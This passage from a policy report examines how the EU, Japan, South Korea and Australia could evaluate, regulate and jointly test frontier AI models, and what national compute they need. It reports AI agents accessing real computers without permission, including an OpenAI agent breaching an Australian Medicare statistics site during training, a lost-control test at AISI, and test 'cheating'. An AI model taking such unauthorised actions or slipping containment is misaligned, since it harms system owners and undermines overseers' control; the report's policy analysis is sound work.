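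The hacks are a difficult first case because they happened during testing, which lawyers told reporters is covered by the Act's research exclusion. The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well, even though the agents reached real computers. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

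That argument has some support in the Code, which asks signatories to manage risk from a model's development onwards. But a voluntary code cannot extend a law's scope. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office will have trouble examining models that a company uses only internally. These may be the company's most capable models, and METR has examined some of them only because developers let it.

The EU has so far gained more from voluntary access than from compulsion. In June 2026, before the powers applied, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its newest model but Anthropic had not yet done so, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic did offer Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The approaching powers may have encouraged these offers,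 but both companies had already been sharing models with AISI for years, though no law required it.

### Thirty-eight safety specialists

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official whom Soares interviewed. The safety unit had 38 people and the regulation and compliance unit had 34. In June, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. By either count, the unit is less than half the size of AISI's technical staff, and it also has to support legal cases that must hold up in court.

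Even if the office divided its 38 safety specialists among only eight companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI), each would get fewer than five. A proper evaluation needs experts in biology and cybersecurity as well as engineers who can get a model to show its full ability. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years".

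The office can buy some of the skills it lacks. In 2025 the Commission put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including tests for biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. That could pay for a useful set of tests, but it is a small fraction of the £66 million AISI says it receives each year. The Scientific Panel adds 60 independent experts, and on 9 October it held a special meeting on loss of control and self-improving AI systems, the European Commission reports. Its members serve part-time, and the AI Office still needs staff to act on their alerts.

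The Commission has proposed 38 extra posts at the AI Office for 2027, subject to the EU budget. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus added a requirement that the office receive "adequate resources", but this is subject to the same budget process, so it doesn't guarantee any particular number of staff.

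The office's small staff limits its power to evaluate models more than its power to request documents. A few lawyers and engineers can write a thorough request, and the company then has to do most of the work. To evaluate a model with full access to its weights, the office would need specialists for weeks, a secure place to work and its own containment measures. AISI lost control of a test in July despite having far more experience. For the next year or two, the EU will probably learn more by asking companies how they test their models than by testing models itself.

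### Does EU law change models sold elsewhere?

Companies have sometimes changed their products worldwide to meet European rules because they found it cheaper to follow one strict standard than to run two versions. This is called the Brussels effect, and the usual example is the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the AI Act will have the same effect.

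Christoph (2026) thinks the EU's AI rules mostly will not raise standards in other countries as the GDPR did. The GDPR made companies rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and they then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents, giving European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum, at little extra cost. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may require changes to the model itself, but only if the EU specifies those changes early enough.

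Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model throughout rather than to the products built on it. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the Code will tend to follow it everywhere.

Whether EU requirements change what a developer does elsewhere probably depends on the measure. A company has to protect its model weights everywhere, since a thief could copy them from any data centre that holds them. Tests for dangerous abilities also benefit everyone, because a company that learns from a European evaluation that its model can help make a weapon can use that information in every market. Training a model to refuse certain requests only in some countries is harder, but possible. Classifiers are separate from the model, so a developer could quickly apply stricter filters for European customers alone. Reports and incident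 notices can differ completely between countries.

Companies can also keep a product out of the EU. Meta did this in 2024 with models that handled images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. A developer is more likely to withhold a product if a requirement would weaken it everywhere, so the measures with the greatest potential effect abroad also give companies the most reason to leave. Leaving a market as large as the EU is expensive, but delaying a release by a few months costs less.

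So far this dispute is mainly about incentives. Nobody has shown that a developer changed a model worldwide because of the AI Act. Signatories have used outside evaluators since the Code appeared, but several had already done so before.

### Would enforcement survive American pressure?

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* raises a political objection. Leicht considers the safety and security chapter a good tool for carrying out the Act, but expects enforcement to fail as soon as it becomes burdensome. A developer that dislikes a requirement can ask the US administration for help and use its own economic weight. Leicht also thinks such rules worked best when officials could negotiate them with little public attention, and AI now gets a great deal. The objection is part of a wider case against trying to influence AI development from abroad.

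Events in 2026 partly support this. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The September request to withhold models from AISI also showed how readily developers follow the White House. Four months of enforcement under the AI Act have produced only requests for information, which put little burden on a company.

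But the Commission announced the Google fine despite the risk of retaliation. The EU also kept its rules for frontier models when it delayed others under pressure from business, and its officials are reportedly preparing cases against two leading American AI companies. The hacking cases may be easier to defend in Washington than a competition fine, because Hugging Face is an American company and Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. Leicht's prediction concerns burdensome demands, such as delaying a launch or handing over weights, and the Commission has not yet made one.

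Leicht also doubts that the Act's transparency requirements add much to California's SB 53, which has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If the EU Act only got companies to publish safety plans, American state laws would now provide much of the same benefit.

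The state laws also apply where the companies operate, and OpenAI and Anthropic could withdraw a model from Europe much more easily than they could leave California. An Illinois law of July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU can order an evaluation at any time, but it does not require a yearly audit, and the Code lets companies avoid outside tests in some cases.

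EU law goes beyond SB 53 mainly by letting the Commission inspect models itself. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report, and a company can publish a careful framework without showing anyone the model. The Commission can demand access to a model, order changes and stop its sale, and its largest fines would be hundreds of times those in New York. If it never uses these powers, Leicht will be right that the gain over SB 53 was small. Developers might still answer questions better because they fear the Commission could use its powers, but outsiders have no good way to measure that.

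### How unusual the EU's powers are

No other middle power has comparable rules. Schwab and colleagues based their figure of 22 percent for binding provisions on the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting separately, and noted where a jurisdiction had none. The study does not cover American states, so the Illinois audits do not contradict its finding that only the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

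The count gives a sentence of guidance the same weight as a major legal duty, so a government that publishes a lot of guidance will appear to rely less on law. But the contents of the provisions support the same conclusion. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions address how someone uses an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities usually have to wait until someone misuses it.

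Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, but only five have more than one in each. Four in five of the responsible bodies received their mandates before general-purpose AI became a concern, and most of the duties they enforce fall on businesses they already supervised, such as banks and online platforms. Such a regulator can tell a bank how to use a foreign model but cannot make the developer disclose how the model works.

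## What could Japan, South Korea and Australia add, alone or through joint testing?

Japan, South Korea and Australia each have a public institute that tests AI models. Schwab and colleagues found that none of these institutes can force a developer to act on its findings. South Korean law does place binding duties on developers of the largest models, while Japan relies on guidance. Australia relied mainly on its existing regulators until an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026.

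### Japan: cooperation and purchasing

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after the UK opened its own, inside a government agency that works on software and cybersecurity. That September, the institute published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It has also helped lead international tests.

Under the AI Promotion Act, which Japan's parliament passed in May 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with the government's AI policies. If AI harms people's rights, officials can investigate and then advise the companies responsible. The Act has no fines, so a foreign developer that refused to share a model would break no enforceable rule. Japan has provisions in all four areas that Schwab and colleagues studied, but none is binding. Under its guidance, providers should assess risks but need not send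 the results to any authority.

Guidance may carry more weight in Japan than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". As an example, the expert said the government had issued guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds, and the industry followed it. But this evidence comes from one anonymous interview, and the example involves companies that need licences and have to work with the same ministry for decades. An American AI developer has less to lose by ignoring Japanese officials.

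Japan has firmer control over the AI its government buys. A 2026 guideline on government use of generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets and test their systems. Officials verify a system before its release and again after a major model update. These checks apply only to companies that sell to the government. The seller may be a Japanese firm that has built a product on a foreign model and knows little about how the developer trained it. The government could ask such firms to obtain test results from the developer, which would give the developer a commercial reason to produce them.

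### South Korea: binding duties and small fines

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 within a state-funded electronics research institute. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis, which the UK's AISI still lacks. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, South Korea is the only jurisdiction outside the EU with binding risk-management duties that apply across the economy and reach model developers.

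South Korea's strictest duties begin at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, the same threshold as California's and ten times the EU's. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach it. A company above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Schwab and colleagues note that South Korea can also bring a model into scope by designating it or because of how people use it.

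A large foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. One test of size is an average of at least a million Korean users a day. The representative gives the ministry someone in the country who must answer its letters. This matters most for developers that sell to Koreans only over the internet, and less for OpenAI, which has had an office in Seoul since 2025.

The penalties are very small by comparison, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the law's first year. A company that neglects its risk assessment would normally receive an order to correct the problem, and a fine only if it ignored the order. The fine alone would hardly influence a frontier developer, but an order could damage its reputation with Korean banks and public agencies.

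The law also probably doesn't require anyone to test a model independently. Schwab and colleagues list the Act's Article 30 among binding evaluation duties that reach developers, but their abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. The abstract seems more accurate, because under Article 30 companies need only make an effort to get high-impact AI checked or certified before they offer it.

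The Act does not name catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or loss of control either. It refers to harms in areas such as critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability, so a developer could argue that it had met its duties without testing for the dangers that most concern AISI. The ministry could close this gap through guidance, which its institute could help write.

### Australia: an institute with a small budget

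Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025. The government originally planned for it to deliver technical assessments and publish research (Australian Government, 2025). It would also give existing regulators independent advice (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Keep Australians safe*). The institute works with the Australian Signals Directorate and CSIRO, the national science agency.

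The Australian institute's budget is A$29.4 million over four years, an average of A$7.35 million (roughly US$5 million) a year. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, questions whether that is enough and puts the UK's allocation at about A$460 million, nearly sixteen times as much. Singapore's institute, in a country with far fewer people, gets around A$11 million a year. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a year of Australia's funding would pay for moderate-assurance audits of about five developers and leave nothing for the institute's other work.

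In April 2026 the Australian government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. The company agreed to share findings on new capabilities and risks and to take part in joint evaluations, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026). Anthropic already had similar arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) sets out the two sides' "shared understanding and intent", so Australia has little recourse if Anthropic shares less than the government hoped.

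A month later Australia signed a similar agreement with the UK. The two institutes plan to share information about risks and testing methods, and the agreement could lead to staff exchanges, according to the UK Government. An Australian tester who spent six months at AISI could learn elicitation and containment from its staff, including from their serious mistakes. At the time, Australia's institute was still "being established", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

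The institute has since begun testing frontier systems, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which does not name the models or give any results.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the company's models accessed Australian government sites without permission during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records and that officials learned of the breaches almost three months later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public in September, and OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow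 response.

The direct harm was minor, but the case shows a limit of pre-release testing. The agent was acting on real computers while OpenAI was still training and evaluating its models, so an Australian institute with three weeks' access before launch would have started too late. To prevent such an incident, someone has to check how a developer contains its models during training, which is more like inspecting a laboratory than testing a product.

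Australia's own procedures also made no provision for this kind of breach. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that the government had designed them for malicious attacks. Officials weren't sure how novel the breach was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. The review called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but the company's later cooperation constructive.

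An Australian parliamentary committee proposed much closer supervision. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). METR's staff have worked on OpenAI's premises for a few days at a time, but a permanent observer could notice a problem that the company had not yet decided to disclose. The committee also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia, though a developer could avoid this by training elsewhere.

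### A new Australian regulator

On 10 November the government announced a broader plan. Its standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The requirements also include third-party evaluation, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

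A new Australian regulator would be able to penalise companies that break the rules or refuse independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would do the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This would separate the testers from the officials who impose penalties, but developers might still hesitate to show the institute their unfinished safeguards.

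The EU's powers to inspect models had already applied since August when Albanese called Australia "a first-mover". But the Australian plan could go further than EU law, because the government wants to cover development as well as release. The AI Act's exclusion for research makes it hard for the Commission to act on accidents in a developer's own tests. Australia would need to draft its law carefully, because training usually takes place in another country under that country's law. It could justify applying its own law by pointing to harm in Australia, and would probably have to enforce penalties through a company's Australian business.

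The plan is not yet law, and the government had not set the penalties when the plan was announced. The review also recommended that the government consider creating a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but several are only to consider or explore an option.

Finding staff may be the larger problem. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the plan's skilled testers would come from. The institute will also have trouble assessing every frontier company that operates in Australia if its budget stays at A$7.35 million a year. It could concentrate on a few models, hire private evaluators at the developers' expense, or rely partly on other countries' tests.

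### The international network

The obvious place for Japan, South Korea and Australia to pool tests is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This network of national institutes began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its new name in December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. The UK took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

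The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network has also shifted its focus to the science of evaluation. Members now work on questions such as how to run automated tests and report their results, which they can agree on even if they disagree about which risks are intolerable. The narrower purpose probably made it easier for the United States to stay involved. CAISI, the American testing body, hosted the December meeting in San Diego, and its parent agency said in February that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). Other members pursue their own interests too, but only the United States can cut off access to most of the models they want to test.

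The network has run three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, was a small trial on an open-weight model from Meta. Institutes asked the model similar questions and compared their results to learn how differences in method affected the scores.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia and South Korea also took part, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Both people and another AI model graded the answers.

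The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI grader when compared with human reviewers. A country that translates an English test and has a model grade it could therefore be misled by both the prompts and the grading. Based on the exercise, the organisers recommended translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human graders.

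The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. One part tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other tested cyber abilities. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Because an agent's score depends heavily on elicitation, the participants focused on problems with testing methods and did not try to rank the models. AISI described the goal as building common best practices.

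These exercises have made national tests easier to compare, and the network published a best-practice document in 2026. But the exercises provide little evidence that the network can influence a developer, because much of the testing used open-weight models, which can be tested without anyone's permission, and was mainly meant to improve the tests. Agreement on methods would matter more if several members later demanded the same evidence from the same company.

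### What each country could test best

The clearest reason to test models in Japan and South Korea is language. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Korean, and an attacker anywhere could exploit that with translation software. Fraud tests also need native speakers. Japanese and Korean speakers change their verbs and vocabulary depending on whom they are addressing, so only someone who knows the language well can judge whether a fake message from a bank or a relative would fool its target.

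Japan could also specialise in testing AI that controls robots and factories. Its manufacturers have the data, machines and engineers to build realistic tests. A useful test would put a model in charge of a simulated production line, give it conflicting instructions and check whether it obeyed a command to stop. Testers could then repeat the most important cases on real equipment behind a safety barrier. Few AI developers have comparable factories, so they are less likely to have already found the faults these tests would reveal.

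South Korea could do similar work for chip plants, where a small error can ruin valuable products, and for the large online services that Koreans use every day. Its government's programme to build Korean models may also help, because if participating companies shared their weights, the institute could practise methods it cannot yet use on a closed American model.

Australia has less industrial knowledge but has reasons to specialise in public services and critical infrastructure. It has the records of a real intrusion by an AI agent, and its institute already works with the Australian Signals Directorate. In October 2026, Australia had to take several government websites offline after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. Testers could build copies of such systems and check whether an agent would break into them while doing an unrelated task.

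Australia's institute has also completed a project with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, on the risks that arise when AI agents interact without supervision. In New South Wales, a 2026 framework requires state agencies to ask whether an AI system resists shutdown and whether it shows deception or self-preservation. Schwab and colleagues found only four provisions on such tests in their sample, and three were in that framework. The state wrote the questions for its own purchases, but a national institute could turn them into tests of frontier models.

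These strengths are still mostly potential. None of the three countries has publicly shown that a test its institute ran alone led a developer to change a frontier model. Local tests are also more likely to reveal problems with particular products and uses than to settle whether a model could help build a weapon. But a developer has more reason to listen to a tester who finds something new than to another institute that repeats AISI's cyber tests.

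### Three ways to share the work

The most open form of cooperation would be full sharing, where each institute gives the others its tasks, transcripts and results. Pooled results would support stronger claims. If three institutes each ran the same test 300 times without a failure, combining their 900 runs would lower the highest plausible failure rate from about 1 percent to about 0.33 percent. The institutes could also check each other's transcripts for broken tasks or cheating.

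Full sharing also makes test questions and methods of defeating safeguards more likely to leak. The institutes could limit this risk by sharing old tasks and keeping current ones secret, but they would then lose much of the benefit of sharing when they test a new model.

Under a division of labour, each institute would test for the risks it understands best. AISI might lead on cyberattacks and biological weapons, Japan on robotics and Australia on agents in public services. This would save money and let small institutes build expertise. The developer also would not have to answer the same questions five times during a testing window that may last only a week.

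This division of work would make every member depend on one team for each risk. If the network had relied on AISI for cyber tests in September 2026, the American request to withhold new models would have left every other member without results. A specialist team could also make a mistake that nobody else would catch. The most serious risks probably need at least two teams, even though this would reduce the savings.

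The last option is mutual recognition, where one government accepts another's result without repeating the test. Japan, South Korea and Australia already do this for the security of IT products under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. An approved laboratory in one country tests a product, and the other members accept the resulting certificate. For most products the arrangement covers only the lower levels of assurance, because governments are less willing to rely on foreign testers when the stakes are high.

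Recognition is harder for frontier models than for firewalls or smart cards. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that two competent institutes could report very different results for the same model just because they count cheating differently. Until the network agrees on how to handle such choices, recognition would work best for simple tests, such as whether a model refuses a standard set of requests in Japanese. For tests of dangerous abilities, a government would want to see the method and at least some of the transcripts.

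### Could they form an evaluation consortium?

A more ambitious proposal is an international evaluation consortium. The network lets institutes compare methods, but each still has to negotiate its own access to models. A consortium would make one agreement with each developer on behalf of all its members, specifying which versions it could test, how long the test would last and who would see the results. It could then send a joint team or assign each part of the work to the best-qualified institute.

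This would be affordable. If a high-assurance audit cost $4 million a year per developer, which fits Brundage and colleagues' estimate, auditing five developers would cost $20 million a year. The UK, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Australia would each pay $4 million if they split the cost equally. Paying that much would use most of the Australian institute's current budget, so the members might do better to contribute in proportion to their economies.

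A consortium could also make it harder for developers to refuse requests. A developer might ignore a request from Australia alone, but the five members together account for a large part of its foreign market. This would help only if the members agreed on how to respond to a refusal. Japan relies on cooperation and South Korea has barely any fines, while the EU can order a product off its market. If the group acts by consensus, it could ask for no more than its least demanding member wants.

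Confidentiality will probably be the first obstacle. A developer that gives AISI the prototype of a safeguard has not agreed to show it to four other governments, and each new recipient could leak it. The consortium could give most members only a summary, for example that testers found three serious flaws and the developer fixed two before release. This would protect the details, but the other members would have to trust the testers who saw them.

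The EU's role adds a legal complication because its AI Office is both a member of the network and a regulator whose findings can lead to large fines. A developer that tells AISI in confidence about a weakness may object if the report reaches the AI Office, and Australia's planned regulator would raise the same concern. One solution would be to bar members from using shared findings as evidence for a penalty, while leaving them free to investigate the same problem with their own powers. Some regulators would find this restriction hard to accept after an alarming result.

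Security clearances would divide the members further. Australia and the UK have long shared secrets through the Five Eyes, which does not include Japan or South Korea. Japan introduced its clearance system for sensitive economic information only in 2025. A small group of members would probably have to run any tests that draw on classified knowledge and give the rest only a conclusion. Japan and South Korea could participate fully in tests of robots, fraud or languages, where little of the material would be secret.

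Access is also unequal. When Anthropic signed its agreement with Australia, it named the American, British and Japanese institutes as similar partners, but not South Korea's. A developer may reasonably give its best access to the most experienced testers, but this leaves newer institutes with fewer chances to gain experience. Joint teams could help if Korean or Australian staff worked under AISI's security rules. The team members would still be foreign nationals under American law, so another order like the one of June 2026 could shut out the whole team.

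## How much domestic computing power is useful, and for what?

A joint testing team would need access and skilled people far more than chips. But the UK, the EU and South Korea have made domestic compute a large part of their AI plans, and they want it for much more than testing. The most demanding use takes more than a thousand times as many chips as the least demanding.

| Use | Chips needed, in H100-equivalents |
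|---|---|
| Running evaluations | None if the developer runs the model; up to several hundred for open-weight models |
| Safety research on open-weight models | Hundreds to a few thousand |
| Running AI for public services | Thousands to tens of thousands |
| Hosting a foreign company's data centre | Tens of thousands to a million |
| Training a frontier model | Several hundred thousand or more |

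When a developer runs the model, testers need only a budget for tokens. To run a trillion-parameter open-weight model themselves, they would need sixteen H100s per copy, or 800 for fifty copies at once.

Researchers who retrain models need more computing power. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, and many large models activate only some of their parameters for any one token. Training an existing model with 40 billion active parameters on another ten billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 256 H100s could finish in about six and a half hours at 40 percent of their peak speed. A team might also train a small model from scratch, for example to see whether removing dangerous material from the data makes it safer. Training a model with seven billion parameters on 500 billion tokens would occupy the same chips for about two and a half days. Three thousand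 chips could therefore support about a dozen such teams at once.

The computing needs of public services are harder to estimate because nobody knows how much officials will use AI. Suppose 500,000 civil servants each use a million tokens a day, including the documents the model reads for them. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter in use, so the same large model would need 4 × 10²² FLOP a day. Chips that process requests as they arrive often wait for data, so assume they reach only 10 percent of peak speed. The service would need about 4,600 H100s running around the clock, or 14,000 if all the requests came within eight hours. AI agents that work on one task for hours could multiply these numbers.

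### What could Jupiter train?

Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, shows how far a national machine is from the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues list it as operational with 24,000 AI chips, each roughly equal to an H100. If one team had the whole machine for 90 days and used 40 percent of its peak speed, it would get:

24,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

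That is more than seven times the EU's threshold for systemic risk (10²⁵ operations) and three-quarters of California's threshold (10²⁶). Jupiter would pass the EU's threshold in 12 days and California's in about four months. Europe could therefore use Jupiter, which it already has, to train a model that EU law presumes to pose systemic risk, if the scientists who share the machine gave it up for those 12 days.

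But the thresholds are well below what leading developers now use. Training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to outside estimates. Jupiter would need 20 months to match that, and developers have built much larger clusters since. In May 2026 the largest AI data centre was Meta's Prometheus in the United States, with 760,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Running all of Prometheus for 90 days would produce about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 30 times what Jupiter could produce in the same period. This figure is the site's capacity, and Meta may never devote all of it to one model for that long.

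The gap is also growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a data centre planned to match the record at the time of its approval would be about a thirtieth the size of the new record holder if it opened 34 months later.

### Working machines and announcements

The public machines operating today are large enough for research and testing. Many of the bigger projects are only plans, and some of the most prominent British ones stalled in 2026.

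| Project | Chips working | Chips promised | Cost and power | Owner or operator | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | – | £225 million | University of Bristol, with public funding | Running since 2025 |
| Loughton, UK | None | 23,040 | £2 billion; 50 MW, later 90 MW | Nscale | Grid power expected in the 2030s |
| Stargate UK | None | 8,000, later 31,000 | – | OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale | Paused in April 2026 |
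| Jupiter, Germany | 24,000 | – | About €500 million | EU and German public bodies | Running |
| Sines, Portugal | 32,000 H100-equivalents | 470,000 H100-equivalents | – | Nscale, for Microsoft | Expansion projected for September 2027 |
| EU gigafactories | None | At least 600,000 at seven sites | €30 billion | Industry-led consortia | Bidding under way; target of mid-2028 |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128 | – | – | AIST, a public research institute | Running since 2025 |
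| Nvidia's supply plan for South Korea | – | More than 260,000 | – | Government and several large companies | Announced October 2025 |

In Britain, the Loughton site in Essex was meant to hold the country's largest AI supercomputer. Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres and rents out the chips, planned to open it in 2026, then in 2027. InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026) reports that the local network operator told Nscale it could not supply the power until the early 2030s. In March 2026 the land was still a scaffolding yard. Microsoft, the project's only publicly announced customer, withdrew in October, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026) reports that Nscale remains committed to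 the site. Nscale has also discussed generating power there with the energy company Bloom, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*.

OpenAI paused its British project, Stargate UK, in April. It had planned to start with 8,000 chips in north-east England, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). OpenAI blamed regulation and energy costs, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that the company was also cutting its spending plans before a stock-market listing. British electricity prices are probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI also failed to reach a deal for capacity at an Nscale site in Norway, where power is cheap. Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 chips there instead, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From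 OpenAI* (2026).

British ministers have acknowledged that the UK is unlikely to become a leading location for data centres that train frontier models, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*. This matters little for safety research, because AISI already has priority access to the national research machines, and Isambard-AI alone has more chips than a dozen research teams would need.

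The EU's main plan is a set of "gigafactories", large AI data centres that companies would build with public support. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives minimums of 75,000 advanced chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of three larger ones. The smaller sites can open with only 25,000 chips, about as many as Jupiter has, according to Agence Europe.

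Most of the money is still uncertain. DW (2026) reports that the plan calls for €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. Open Future counts only about €1 billion in firm EU commitments, which member states are expected to match. Most of the public money would come from the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034. The public money would buy time on the machines, making the public sector an "anchor customer", as EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes it.

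The timetable has already slipped. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that buys supercomputers, originally wanted all bids by 12 November 2026, but later extended the deadline to 3 December for larger sites. It gave smaller sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments can finish their budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Winners have up to 18 months from signing a contract to begin operating, so a smaller site that took the full period would open in August 2028 at the earliest. That is after the Commission's target of mid-2028, reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

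A completed gigafactory would still provide substantial computing power. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in December 2025, which Epoch AI counts as roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. With chips of that type, one large gigafactory could match Grok 4's training compute in about two months, but at least three years after Grok 4 came out. Epoch AI projects that the biggest American site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Newer chips would increase the gigafactory's computing power, but American companies will be buying them too.

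Japan, South Korea and Australia had few large AI clusters in operation. Epoch AI found that Japan had only a marginal share of the world's AI clusters as of May 2025, despite its long experience with scientific supercomputers. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, includes a June 2026 survey that found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation in South Korea or Australia (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The chips in those two countries may be spread over many smaller sites, or their owners may not disclose them.

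Their plans are much larger. Developers have announced projects of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt in South Korea, and plan sites of several hundred megawatts in Japan and Australia, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. At Abilene's power use per chip, 3 gigawatts could run up to 1.5 million chips, nearly six times as many as Nvidia has promised South Korea. It is better to treat a project of that size as an ambition until someone has ordered the chips and secured the power.

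### Why does building take so long?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to explain where companies put data centres. They modelled a hypothetical 100-megawatt site over twelve years in each of ten countries, including the UK, France, Germany, South Korea and Australia but not Japan. For each country, they estimated construction and electricity costs, taxes, revenue and the time from project approval to the first working chips.

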